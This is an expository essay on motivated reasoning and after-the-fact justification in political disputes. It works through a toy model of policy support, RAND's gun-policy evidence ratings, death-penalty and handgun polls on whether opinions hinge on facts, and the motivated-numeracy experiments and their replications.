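# Why settling the facts may not change minds: motivated reasoning and after-the-fact justification in political disputes

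## The parts of a policy opinion and where a fact can fail to reach it

People who argue about public policy often argue about facts, assuming that an opponent who accepts the facts will change their mind. Psychologists and political scientists have tested that assumption for decades, often in studies of gun control and the death penalty. Some people change their opinion when the evidence changes. Others accept the evidence but keep their opinion, or change it only temporarily. Explanations for why opinions persist often draw on two ideas. Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or remembers evidence. Post-hoc justification, or rationalization, is a reason that a person produces after making a judgment and then presents as its basis.

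In an invented but ordinary case, a man opposes a bill that would make handgun buyers wait ten days to collect the gun. When a friend asks why, he says the wait would do no good because anyone set on killing will find a way. The friend takes him through the studies, and he concedes that the wait would probably prevent some deaths, especially suicides. He still opposes the bill, but now he says the state has no business making a law-abiding buyer wait. A week later, in another conversation, he again says that waiting periods do no good.

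He might be dishonest. Or he might have cared about the buyer's freedom all along, and given the other reason first because it is easier to defend in front of other people. He might also have half believed the studies and then forgotten them. Separating the parts of his position helps to tell these possibilities apart.

His *factual belief* is what he takes to be true about the world, here whether the wait prevents deaths. The *weight* is how much that belief counts when he decides about the bill. Two people can be equally sure that the wait saves lives but give that belief different weight, because one thinks preventing suicide is a proper job for gun law and the other doesn't. He also has *values that do not depend on the belief*, such as a right to own weapons that he would defend whatever the number of deaths. His *policy opinion*, which results from all of these, is whether he supports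 the bill and how strongly. His *justification* is the reason he gives for the opinion, which may or may not be what produced it. In the scene, he gives two different justifications in one conversation while his opinion stays the same, which is some reason to suspect that the first justification never had much influence on his opinion.

### A simple model

As an illustration only, the pieces can be put into one line of arithmetic:

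support = v + w × p

Here p is the person's estimate of the probability that the law saves lives, w is the weight they give to saving lives, and v is everything else that bears on their opinion, with objections counted as negative. The person supports the law if the total is above zero and opposes it if the total is below zero. The justification has no symbol because a person can change their stated reason without changing p, w or v.

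If w is 4 and the friend's evidence raises p from 0.3 to 0.9, the fact contributes 3.6 to the total instead of 1.2, a gain of 2.4. The effect of that gain depends on v.

| Everything else (v) | Support before, p = 0.3 | Support after, p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at -2 | -0.8 | +1.6 |
| Stays at -5 | -3.8 | -1.4 |
| Shifts from -2 to -4.5 once he grants the fact | -0.8 | -0.9 |

With v at -2 the opinion flips. The tipping point is the value of p at which the total is zero, which is -v/w, or 0.5 in this case. The fact is a crux for this person, meaning a factual question whose answer would change his policy opinion. (Double crux, a technique for structured disagreement, has two opponents look for one question that would change both their minds.)

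With v at -5, the tipping point is 1.25. No probability is that high, so this man would oppose the law even if he were certain that it saves lives. He has still moved by 2.4, as far as the man who flipped. A survey with only "for" and "against" as answers would record no change in him, while one with a rating scale would record a large change. Whether a researcher finds that facts changed opinions can therefore depend on the form of the question.

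In the last row, the man fully accepts the fact, and p rises as much as it does for the others, but his remaining objections grow by 2.5 and cancel the gain. He ends at -0.9, close to the -0.8 where he began. Someone who met him only afterwards could easily think he had always had strong independent objections, but a person with v at -4.5 from the start would have begun at -3.3. Detecting this kind of shift therefore requires measuring the objections both before and after the evidence arrives. Even a measured shift would not prove bad faith, because granting that the law works may have made him think seriously about its drawbacks for the first time.

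A small w can also keep his opinion from changing much, even when he believes the fact. With v at -2 and w at only 1, the same evidence moves his support from -1.7 to -1.1.

The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats "saves lives" as a yes-or-no matter, when a law might save five people a year or five hundred. It also lumps other factual beliefs into v. The man may object partly because a ten-day wait could leave a threatened woman unarmed, and how often that happens is a factual question, like the number of suicides.

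### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the most influential explanation of why v might shift just when p rises, or why p might not rise despite good evidence, in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the experiments up to that time. Psychologists then disagreed about whether wishes affected reasoning at all. Many results that looked like wishful thinking could be explained by people starting with different beliefs and so reasonably drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. Kunda proposed that motives do affect reasoning, and that they do so through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories a person searches, which rules of inference he uses and which pieces of evidence he stops to examine.

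She separated two kinds of motive. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is. In the experiments she reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions. But someone who knows only a poor method will still get a poor answer, however hard he tries. A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, and favors the memories and methods most likely to lead there. In the waiting-period case, the man would try to find out how large the effect on suicide is if he had an accuracy goal, and would look for a flaw in the study if he had a directional one.

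Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a case for it that would look defensible to an impartial observer. This limit is the part of her account that people most often leave out. She also thought that people usually don't notice that their search for the case was lopsided. Some of her evidence came from experiments she ran with Rasyid Sanitioso on how students see themselves. Students led to think that introversion helps people succeed rated themselves as less extraverted than students who heard the opposite. But most of these students were extraverts to begin with and still rated themselves as extraverts, because their memories of their own behavior limited how far they could shade the truth.

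The limit suggests that the man in the waiting-period example conceded as much as he did because his friend's studies were too good for him to put together a respectable case against them. It also suggests that a directional goal would next lead him to argue from v, which offers more room than p because no study can refute a claim about what the state may ask of a law-abiding buyer. Kunda's experiments did not test this extrapolation from her account. Her account also leaves open what makes a conclusion attractive. One later proposal is identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they value.

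### What "settling the facts" could mean for gun laws

If a directional goal needs a defensible case, the strength of the evidence matters a good deal. The fullest survey of the evidence on American gun laws is *The Science of Gun Policy*, from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that spent ten years on its Gun Policy in America project. The fifth and last scheduled edition (RAND, 2026) came out in January. It covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first.

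RAND gives a rating to each pairing of a law with an outcome, so a single law can have strong evidence for one effect and next to none for another. The ratings run from "inconclusive" through "limited" and "moderate" to "supportive", the highest. RAND awards the upper three sparingly. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, noted of the previous edition that few pairings got past "inconclusive". Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, went through the new edition law by law, and the main ratings in her account are these:

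| Rating | Effects, as Napoletano reports them |
| --- | --- |
| Supportive | Safe-storage laws reduce firearm suicides, unintentional shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. Minimum purchase ages above the federal level reduce firearm suicides among young people. Stand-your-ground laws increase homicides. Shall-issue carry laws increase homicides and violent crime. |
| Moderate | Waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. Background checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides, and extending the checks to private sales reduces total homicides. Gun prohibitions for people under domestic-violence restraining orders reduce killings of intimate partners. |
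| Limited | Permit-to-purchase laws reduce homicides. Red-flag laws, which let courts remove guns from people in crisis, reduce suicides. Bans on high-capacity magazines reduce mass shootings. |

Two entries in the top row concern laws that loosen restrictions. Stand-your-ground laws widen the legal protection for using deadly force in public, and shall-issue laws require officials to give a carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. So the facts can weigh against a person's support for a law as well as his opposition to one. The waiting period from the opening scene is one step below the top. The friend's case was good but not conclusive, and a p of 0.9 is perhaps a little high.

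Many of the policies people fight about have weaker evidence behind them. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes RAND's new edition, which rates the evidence as inconclusive for the effect of assault-weapon bans on homicides and mass shootings, and for the effect of magazine bans on homicides. The article then refers to the "observed inefficacy" of such bans, which doesn't follow, because an inconclusive rating means that researchers can't yet tell. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had warned against this reading of the third edition, noting that policies with weak evidence behind them "might well be quite effective". The same caution applies to advocates who treat a "limited" rating as proof.

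The size of a policy's effect is a separate question from how confident we are in it. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, RAND researchers estimated the effects of six classes of gun law on deaths five or more years after a state adopted them. The effects of individual policies were generally small and quite uncertain, and laws to keep guns from children had the highest probability of reducing deaths. A person could accept these findings and reasonably ask whether a small effect is worth the burden of the law.

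Some facts about guns settle little about any particular law. RAND reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, but this is a statistical association and does not establish what a ten-day waiting period would do.

Research is also thin on the outcomes that matter most to many gun owners. Napoletano points to major gaps in the research on defensive gun use and on hunting and recreation. RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* lists eight types of policy, out of 18, for which no study met RAND's criteria. These are factual questions that the model included in v, and an opponent who accepts that a law reduces deaths may be relying on beliefs about these outcomes that nobody has tested well. Those beliefs may stay untested for some time. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) reports that RAND has ended both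 the policy project and a research fund that had put more than $33 million into 74 studies of gun violence, as federal funding declined and private donors grew wary.

Specialists, at least, do seem to disagree mainly about p. RAND surveyed gun policy experts early in the project and concluded, in the overview reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Rand’s Gun Policy in America Initiative Releases Research Analysis* (2018), that they disagreed about what the laws would do and were not divided primarily over what gun policy should achieve. It is much less clear whether the same holds for everyone else, and the man in the scene is a reason to doubt it.

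### Where the path can break

Between the evidence and the policy opinion there are six places where a fact can get lost:

- The person discounts the evidence, so p hardly rises.
- He accepts the fact, but it carries too little weight against everything else to change his opinion.
- He accepts the fact and then changes what it means or whether it matters, as in the last row of the model's table.
- The reason he gave was never the cause of his opinion, so refuting it leaves the opinion where it was.
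- Changing sides would cost him the trust of people he depends on, which gives him a motive to resist at any of the other points.
- His opinion does move, and over the following days or weeks it rebounds towards where it started.

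## How far opinions depend on the disputed fact

The friend in the waiting-period example could have saved time by asking the man what he would think of the bill if he were wrong about its effect on deaths. If he says he would oppose it anyway, his opinion doesn't depend on that effect, and going through the studies probably won't change his mind.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree look for a factual question whose answer could change either person's mind. In one illustration, Alice opposes gun control but would support it if she learned that it lowers crime, and Bob supports it but would oppose it if he learned that it raises crime. Once they know this about each other, they can set aside their arguments about tyranny and mass shootings and look up the research on gun control and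 crime.

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that pairs like Alice and Bob are rare. On most complicated questions, a thoughtful person's view rests on many considerations, so losing one lowers their confidence without reversing their view. For example, Lewis would expect to remain fairly skeptical of God's existence for other reasons even if someone convinced him that the argument from evil fails.

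Suppose a man has five factual objections to a gun law, each counting for -1, for a total of -5. Evidence that completely reverses one of them, from -1 to +1, raises his support only to -3. He would have to change his mind about three of the five before he supported the law. No single objection is a crux, though each one matters to him. If he concedes one point and stays opposed, it would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't care about facts.

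Lewis also pointed out that a crux for one person need not be a crux for the other. Bob might change sides over crime, while Alice mainly worries that registration will lead to confiscation. He thinks good philosophers do better with a looser method, in which each person names the considerations that most affect their confidence and the two discuss them in order of importance. They expect to shift each other's confidence a little, but seldom to convert each other. Defenders of double crux reply that single deciding points are more common than one would think, especially when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do.

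### What people say when someone asks them

Pollsters have asked people whether their opinions depend on the disputed fact, most often about the death penalty. In 1974, Ellsworth and Ross surveyed 500 people in Northern California, and they reported the results in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983). The survey found that 58.8% favored the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Most people on each side said they would keep their view even if they were wrong about whether executions deter murder.

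The Californians also knew little about the factual issues, and they tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Supporters who believed in retribution usually also agreed that the death penalty deters murderers. Ellsworth and Ross took this as a sign that people had not based their opinions on these reasons. They suggested that the opinions might instead be emotional expressions of how people see themselves ideologically. But someone who reaches a view for one good reason may also come to accept the other arguments for it without checking them carefully.

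Gallup asked national samples a similar question in 1985, 1986 and 1991. According to Gross and Ellsworth (1994), in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, 72%, 73% and 69% of supporters said they would still favor the death penalty if it did not lower the murder rate. Combining these answers with the overall levels of support in Gallup's *Support for Death Penalty Steady at 64%* (2005) gives a rough idea of what would happen if everyone came to believe that executions don't deter:

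| Poll | Favor the death penalty | Share of supporters who would still favor it | Support that would remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1985 | 72% | 72% | 52% |
| January 1986 | 70% | 73% | 51% |
| June 1991 | 76% | 69% | 52% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Bunk's *How and Why Public Opinion on the Death Penalty Changed*, which summarizes an analysis of the Gallup data, gives a slightly higher figure for 1986, 55%. In 1985, most opponents would not change their view either. Gross and Ellsworth give both 67% and 61% as the share, so the exact number is uncertain.

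More than a quarter of supporters said that the fact would change their opinion, so these results don't prove that it is irrelevant, though Gross and Ellsworth come close to saying so. Someone arguing about deterrence with a randomly chosen supporter would probably fail to change that person's mind, but a campaign that somehow persuaded the whole country would turn a majority of about three to one into a nearly even split.

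The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, includes a comparable question about handguns. According to *Policy Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan, 70.6% of all respondents agreed that "There should be more legal restrictions on handguns in our society." Of those who agreed, 62.9% would still want more restrictions if "research proves that more legal restrictions on handguns would increase violent crime," so overall support would fall to about 44% (0.706 × 0.629). If research proved instead that restrictions reduce violent crime, support would rise to 82%.

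The same figures give a rough idea of how common people like Alice and Bob are. About 37% of supporters are like Bob and would drop their support if restrictions raised crime. The rise from 70.6% to 82% means that about 39% of non-supporters would become supporters if restrictions lowered crime, assuming no current supporter changed sides. If a random supporter met a random non-supporter, crime would be a crux for both about one time in seven (0.37 × 0.39 ≈ 0.14). That is probably an overestimate, because the non-supporters include people who had no firm view to begin with. Lewis seems to be right that double cruxes are uncommon on this subject, at least when the proposed crux is crime. But single cruxes are fairly common, and evidence can change someone's mind even if only one person has a crux.

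Caplan compared the handgun result with one on the minimum wage, where the disputed fact seems to matter more. About 80% of people wanted to raise the minimum wage, but only 40% would do so if it meant fewer jobs for low-paid workers. Support fell by half, compared with a little over a third for handguns. Caplan was arguing with the economist Donald Wittman, who held that voters' mistaken beliefs about policy do little harm because people would want the same policies even if corrected. Both results are evidence against this, but Caplan admitted he was surprised how well support for gun control held up, since a law that raises violent crime would defeat what most people suppose is its purpose. Some supporters may have been thinking of suicides and accidents, which the question left out.

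### How far to trust the answers

Caplan suspected another explanation, that respondents refused to accept the hypothetical. A woman who is sure that handgun restrictions save lives may hear "research proves that they increase violent crime", think no honest research could prove it, and answer according to what she already believes. Her answer then suggests that the fact makes no difference to her, when it might be the main basis of her opinion. To the extent that people do this, the polls understate how much opinions depend on facts.

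People can also misjudge how they would react, in either direction. They may say "I would still support it" because it sounds principled, or "I would change my mind" because it sounds reasonable, and they don't have to act on either answer at the time. The hypothetical is also simpler than real life, where the evidence is a disputed study showing a modest effect and people have weeks to think of other objections. In the terms of the earlier model, the pollster stipulates p and asks for the total, but v may also change when p really changes.

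Polling trends provide a rough check on the death penalty answers. In *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, Gross (1998) compiled polls showing that about 60% of Americans believed the death penalty deterred crime from 1972 to 1990, but only 51% did by 1991 and 45% by 1997. If the people who told Gallup that they would switch had meant it, support should have dropped noticeably, but in the General Social Survey it stayed between 70% and 76% from 1982 to 1996. Support had also risen in the 1970s and early 1980s while belief in deterrence stayed level. Gross concluded that changes in the belief had no obvious relationship to changes in support.

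So the hypothetical answers may have overstated how much the fact mattered. But national totals are weak evidence about individuals. Some people could have stopped supporting the death penalty because they doubted it deterred murder, while others began supporting it because they feared crime, which most people wrongly thought was still rising. Support did fall later, to 64% by 2005, and in 2006 only 34% of Americans told Gallup that the death penalty deters murder. But courts had also been finding innocent people on death row in those years, and the governor of Illinois, who supported the death penalty, had halted executions there for that reason. The polls therefore can't show how much of the decline came from doubts about deterrence and how much from wrongful convictions.

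In the 1991 poll, only 13% of supporters named deterrence as a reason for favoring the death penalty, while 50% said "a life for a life" and 19% said it stops the murderer from killing again. Yet in the same year, 31% said they would no longer favor the death penalty if it did not lower the murder rate. Either many supporters relied on deterrence without thinking of it as their reason, or many said they would switch because that seemed the sensible answer.

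Gross also describes a 1994 experiment in which researchers at Berkeley asked four groups for their opinion of the death penalty. One group first heard that it serves justice by giving killers "an eye for an eye", another heard that courts impose it in a way that discriminates against minorities and poor people, a third heard both arguments, and a fourth heard neither. Support ranged from 78% to 82% across the groups, a difference that could be due to chance. On less familiar subjects, such as foreign policy, small changes in wording often shift answers considerably. Most people had evidently made up their minds about the death penalty, and one sentence that they had probably heard before gave them no reason to reconsider. Researchers learn more when they give people substantial real evidence and measure their opinions before and after, as some have done with students taking courses on the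 death penalty.

### Moral conviction and protected values

If half of the death penalty's supporters want a life for a life, that may explain why so many are unmoved by the murder rate. Zeisel and Gallup (1989), in *Death Penalty Sentiment in the United States*, judged that people's views rested mainly on moral considerations and less on practical ones. They estimated that only about a third of supporters might change their minds even if they became convinced that executions don't deter murder and could have life without parole as the alternative.

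Psychologists have two terms for opinions of this kind. A *moral conviction* is an opinion that a person regards as a matter of right and wrong, rather than of preference or of what works. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how closely the opinion is connected to their core moral beliefs. A *protected value* is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of other goods. Someone who says that the state must never execute anybody, no matter how many murders executions would prevent, is expressing a protected value.

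This difference affects whether evidence could change someone's mind. The man in the earlier model whose other objections stood at -5 would still oppose the waiting period if he were certain it saved lives, but he might well support it if it saved ten times as many, because saving lives would then carry more weight. A man who treats the right to buy a gun without delay as a protected value would oppose it no matter how many lives it saved. Researchers could not distinguish the two men with a survey that asked a single hypothetical question, because both would give the same answer.

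A moral opinion can still depend on the facts that the moral view makes relevant. Retribution requires that the person punished committed the crime, so a death penalty supporter who doesn't care about deterrence may care a great deal about wrongful convictions. In a December 2003 Harris poll, reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *PUBLIC OPINION* (2025), 69% of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 37% would still support it if they came to think that courts convict a good many innocent people of murder. That is a drop of nearly half, compared with somewhat more than a quarter in the deterrence questions.

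Support also depends on how many wrongful death sentences people are asked to assume. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the death penalty for persons convicted of murder* (1996) records a 1995 poll whose respondents heard that, by some experts' estimate, one in a hundred people sentenced to death is innocent. 74% said they would still support the death penalty if that were right. Gallup had found 77% in favor that May, so the estimate made little difference. The comparison with the Harris poll is loose, because the two questions come from different years and differ in wording, but it suggests that many supporters would accept a few errors and object to a lot of them. People who hold a protected value don't behave that way. The other supporters in the Harris poll, a little over half, might hold such a value or might just have rejected the premise.

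Moral judgments also change over time. In June 2026 Gallup found that 52% of Americans considered the death penalty morally acceptable and 39% morally unacceptable. The Death Penalty Information Center describes the 52% figure as a record low.

### What gun policy experts disagree about

Gun policy specialists look quite different from the public in these polls. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) updated the RAND survey mentioned earlier, with answers from 173 people, including academics, people nominated by advocacy groups and congressional staff. The experts rated 19 gun policies from very bad to very good and estimated each policy's effect on ten outcomes, such as firearm homicides, hunting and privacy. Their ratings divided them into a permissive camp of 26, closer to the National Rifle Association, and a restrictive camp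 of 147, closer to gun-control groups such as Everytown. The camp sizes depend on whom RAND invited and who answered, so they can't be used to estimate how experts in general are divided.

Smart and colleagues wanted to know whether the camps differ in their aims or in the effects they expect. If the camps want the same things, a single formula with one set of weights on the outcomes should predict both camps' ratings from their estimates. If they want different things, the formula should predict ratings much better with separate weights for each camp. In terms of the simple model, this tests whether the camps share the same w and differ in p.

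Smart and colleagues fitted both versions to 2,339 ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.87 with shared weights and 0.88 with separate weights. On a five-point scale, the shared version came within one point of the actual rating in 92% of cases, and the separate version in 93%. Both camps gave the most weight to reducing firearm homicides, followed by reducing firearm suicides. The researchers concluded that the camps' disagreement is almost entirely about what the laws would do.

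The two camps' estimates are far apart. The median restrictive expert expected a ten-day waiting period to cut firearm suicides by 10%. The median permissive expert expected none of the 19 policies to cut them by more than 5%. The first reason the man in the opening scene gave was that people would find another way, and the camps disagreed about that too. If a policy prevented 100 firearm suicides, the median permissive expert expected 50 additional suicides by other means, and the median restrictive expert expected four. If the experts do share their aims, double crux should work for them, and the number of substituted suicides would be a good place to start.

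Apart from the small size of the permissive camp, there are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Smart and colleagues raise one of them, that experts may adjust their estimates to fit the policies they already prefer. An expert who dislikes waiting periods for some other reason, and therefore convinces himself that they don't prevent suicides, would still fit the formula.

The other problem is that two of the ten "effects" are a policy's effects on the right to bear arms and on privacy. The median restrictive expert thought none of the 19 policies would affect the right to bear arms, while the median permissive expert thought 18 would and rated the ten-day waiting period as at least a moderate threat. No study could settle this disagreement, because it depends on what one thinks the right includes. The analysis nevertheless counts it as a disagreement about effects.

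The clearest examples are gun purchase limits and taxes on firearms and ammunition. The two camps largely agreed that these policies would have little or no effect on deaths and crime, and both expected them to reduce gun sales or recreational shooting. They still rated the policies very differently, and they disagreed about the right to bear arms and privacy. On these two policies, at least, the experts look much more like the man who says the state has no business making a buyer wait. Even in the formula with separate weights, the camps differed most in how much the right to bear arms counted.

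Smart and colleagues did not ask the experts what they would think of a policy if their estimates were wrong, and without that question a close fit between beliefs and opinions is hard to interpret. The Californians whom Ellsworth and Ross surveyed also had beliefs that matched their opinions, since they endorsed nearly every argument on their own side. A formula like RAND's would probably have predicted their views on the death penalty quite well, yet most of them said that being wrong about deterrence would not change those views.

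## Judging unwelcome evidence by a stricter standard

People's factual beliefs may match their policy opinions partly because they examine evidence against their side more critically than evidence for it, a tendency psychologists call *biased assimilation*. Suppose the friend in the waiting-period example had brought two equally good studies, one finding that the wait prevents suicides and one finding that it doesn't. The man might accept the second without much thought and search the first for mistakes.

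Some invented numbers show what this does to p, the estimated probability that the law saves lives. Suppose each study, taken at face value, should change the odds by a factor of three, in opposite directions. An opponent of the law starts at 0.30 and a supporter at 0.70. If both read fairly, the two studies cancel out. If each of them lets the unwelcome study change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, they move apart:

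| | p at the start | After reading both studies fairly | After discounting the unwelcome one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Supporter | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

They have read the same two studies, and the gap between them has grown from 0.40 to about 0.65.

### From a first reaction to a verdict

The classic experiment is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of deterrence with opposite results. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and participants reported afterward that they held their original view more strongly. The last column of the table shows this pattern, although a person's own report of having changed is weaker evidence than a measurement before and after.

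Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) found that people's existing opinions on gun control and affirmative action affected how strong they thought an argument about those issues was. Reading opposing arguments could also make opinions more extreme, mainly among people who already felt strongly.

Their account starts before any deliberate reasoning. A man who has argued about guns for years has feelings about the subject, and the words "waiting period" bring them back before he has considered what the sentence says. If he dislikes where an argument is going, he searches his memory for objections and usually finds some. If he likes it, he has no reason to search, so he accepts it with whatever flaws it has. When he can choose what to read, he picks sources he expects to agree with, so many unwelcome arguments never reach him.

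He can do all this without lying or realizing he is doing it, and still have the defensible case that Kunda thought people need. Nearly every study of a gun law has some real weakness, so even if he looks for weaknesses only in the studies he dislikes, he can give an honest and accurate list of reasons for rejecting them.

### Whether people reject facts to avoid feeling bad

Researchers disagree about how an initial dislike of a fact leads people to reject it. Many assume that people find it uncomfortable to believe something that counts against their own side, and reject it to relieve the discomfort. Lodge and Taber thought the link was more automatic, and that the feeling affects people's thinking whether or not they are trying to feel better.

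In *Motivated political reasoning*, Filip Kiil, a researcher at the Copenhagen Business School, tested the idea that people reject facts to escape discomfort. If that is true, he reasoned, people who can tolerate bad feelings should reject fewer facts. He used three surveys of Danish voters, with 4,186 respondents in total.

In the first survey, people judged four claims about immigration that Kiil attributed to left-wing or right-wing politicians. One was that non-Western immigration costs the welfare state about 33 billion kroner a year. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents' belief in claims that suited their view of immigration was about 31 points higher than in those that didn't. The gap was about as large among people who said they could accept painful feelings as among those who said they couldn't.

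Part of that gap could be sensible distrust, since the claims came from politicians and two of the four were false. So for the second survey, Kiil used only true facts from Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, and showed people only the ones that went against their views. People with the most extreme views on immigration still believed these facts about 27 points less than moderates did.

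Kiil also tried to change how people handled their feelings. Half of the respondents listened to a three-and-a-half-minute recording that guided them to notice an unpleasant sensation and stop struggling against it, while the others heard one that encouraged their minds to wander. The exercise had no detectable effect on belief in the unwelcome facts, but this was a fairly weak test because the exercise raised scores on a measure of acceptance by only 6 points.

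One result in the second survey fit the discomfort explanation. People who said they generally accept their feelings believed the unwelcome facts about 12 points more than people who said they don't. But in the third survey, which Kiil ran partly to check this, people who accept their feelings had just as large a gap in belief between welcome and unwelcome facts as people who don't, whether the source was a politician or the statistics office. People who habitually rethink a situation to feel better had a slightly smaller gap, although the theory predicted a larger one.

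People strongly preferred facts that suited their views, but the most popular explanation for this was poorly supported, at least for Danes and immigration. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, suggests that some people may protect their feelings by accepting a fact but playing down its importance. Kiil asked only whether the claims were correct, so the surveys would have missed this.

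### The skin cream and the gun ban

When someone calls an argument weak, it is hard to tell bias from good judgment, because the person may be right. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) avoided this difficulty in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by using a question with a correct answer. In spring 2013 they surveyed 1,111 American adults and measured their *numeracy*, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. Each person then looked at one small table of invented results and said what it showed.

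For some people, the table described a trial of a new skin cream. One group of patients with rashes had used the cream for two weeks and another group hadn't, and the table gave the number in each group who got better or worse. For others, it described cities that had or hadn't banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns, and gave the number where crime fell or rose over the next year. The numbers below come from Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, who reused the original ones. The last column, which participants did not see, gives the answer away:

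| | Rash got better (or crime fell) | Rash got worse (or crime rose) | Share that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream (or banned concealed handguns) | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

The right comparison is between the two rates of improvement. About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with about 84% of those who didn't use it, so the cream seems to have done harm. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two tempting shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to compare the 223 patients who used the cream and got better with the 75 who used it and got worse. This leaves out the untreated patients, who show how often rashes clear up on their own. The other is to compare the 223 with the 107 who got better without the cream, which doesn't account for the fact that more than twice as many patients used the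 cream as went without it.

They then made a second version of each problem by swapping the column headings, which reverses the correct answer without changing any numbers. In the gun problem above, cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise than cities without one, but at first glance the ban looks like a success. With the headings swapped, cities with a ban were less likely to see crime rise, but at first glance the ban looks like a failure.

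Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, people with higher numeracy scores did better, and three quarters of those in the top tenth chose the right answer. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well. In the gun versions, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and their accuracy depended a good deal on whether the right answer suited their politics.

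Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right with people who got three right. This is how much more likely the high scorers were to read the gun table correctly:

| | When the right answer suited their politics | When it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |

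Both figures in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between people who welcomed the right answer and people who didn't was 25 points among low scorers and 45 points among high scorers. That 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small.

The researchers' explanation is that people stop thinking once they reach a conclusion they like. A liberal who sees that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban likes that result and looks no further. A conservative who sees the same number suspects that something is wrong and checks it against the rest of the table, but only one who is good with numbers will find the mistake. Numeracy therefore helps people mainly when they have a reason to use it. Kahan and colleagues attributed this selective use of numeracy to identity-protective cognition, and they argued that better science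 education would not end such disputes by itself.

Participants in the experiment said what the table showed, but the analysis did not cover whether they believed the result or changed their minds about gun laws. Among people of average politics and numeracy, those who saw the version in which the ban raised crime were 26 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those who saw the version in which it lowered crime. Wishes alone don't explain this gap very well. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, both people's expectations and their wishes affected how they read the table.

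### Whether skill with numbers makes the bias worse

Early replications seemed to support the idea that numerate people are more biased about politics. Connor and colleagues count four sets of studies as successes. Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people, other researchers extended it to issues such as health care and same-sex marriage, and an Australian team found the effect with climate change.

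Connor and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment with 746 people, most of them British. Their political table was about whether a stricter entry policy made recent immigrants more or less radical. People's values affected their answers much as they had in the American experiment. For example, people with egalitarian values were less likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the strict policy worked. But the researchers found no sign that this effect was larger among more numerate people.

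The test had two weaknesses. The researchers ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants, and participants had to spend about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it. Still, the result for numeracy was far from statistically significant.

Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 Americans six tables each, on subjects including gun control, welfare and climate change. Participants again did better when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them, but the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was no larger for them than for less numerate people.

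Baker and colleagues accidentally chose numbers for which one of the two shortcuts, looking only at the top row of the table, always gave the right answer. Their study therefore can't properly test the idea that numerate people see through a misleading first impression only when they dislike it. But it does suggest that stopping too early isn't the whole explanation for the bias, because people still made more mistakes when the answer was unwelcome. Baker and colleagues mention that some may have answered with what they believed about the issue, all things considered, which need not involve any motive.

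The more direct tests have produced evidence against motivated numeracy. Persson and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 3,000 people for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reports that this replication did not find the general link between politics and numeracy that the theory predicts.

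The latter paper also reports a failed replication of its own. If the theory is right, numeracy should help conservatives more when the gun table shows crime rising, and help liberals more when it shows crime falling. In the new data, numeracy helped the same political side more in both versions, and the difference was statistically significant only when the table showed crime rising.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed a study to address objections to the earlier replications and still found no effect, as *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* notes. Some research points the other way. In the first study of *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two made-up studies. It was unclear whether numeracy changed their tendency to favor one side.

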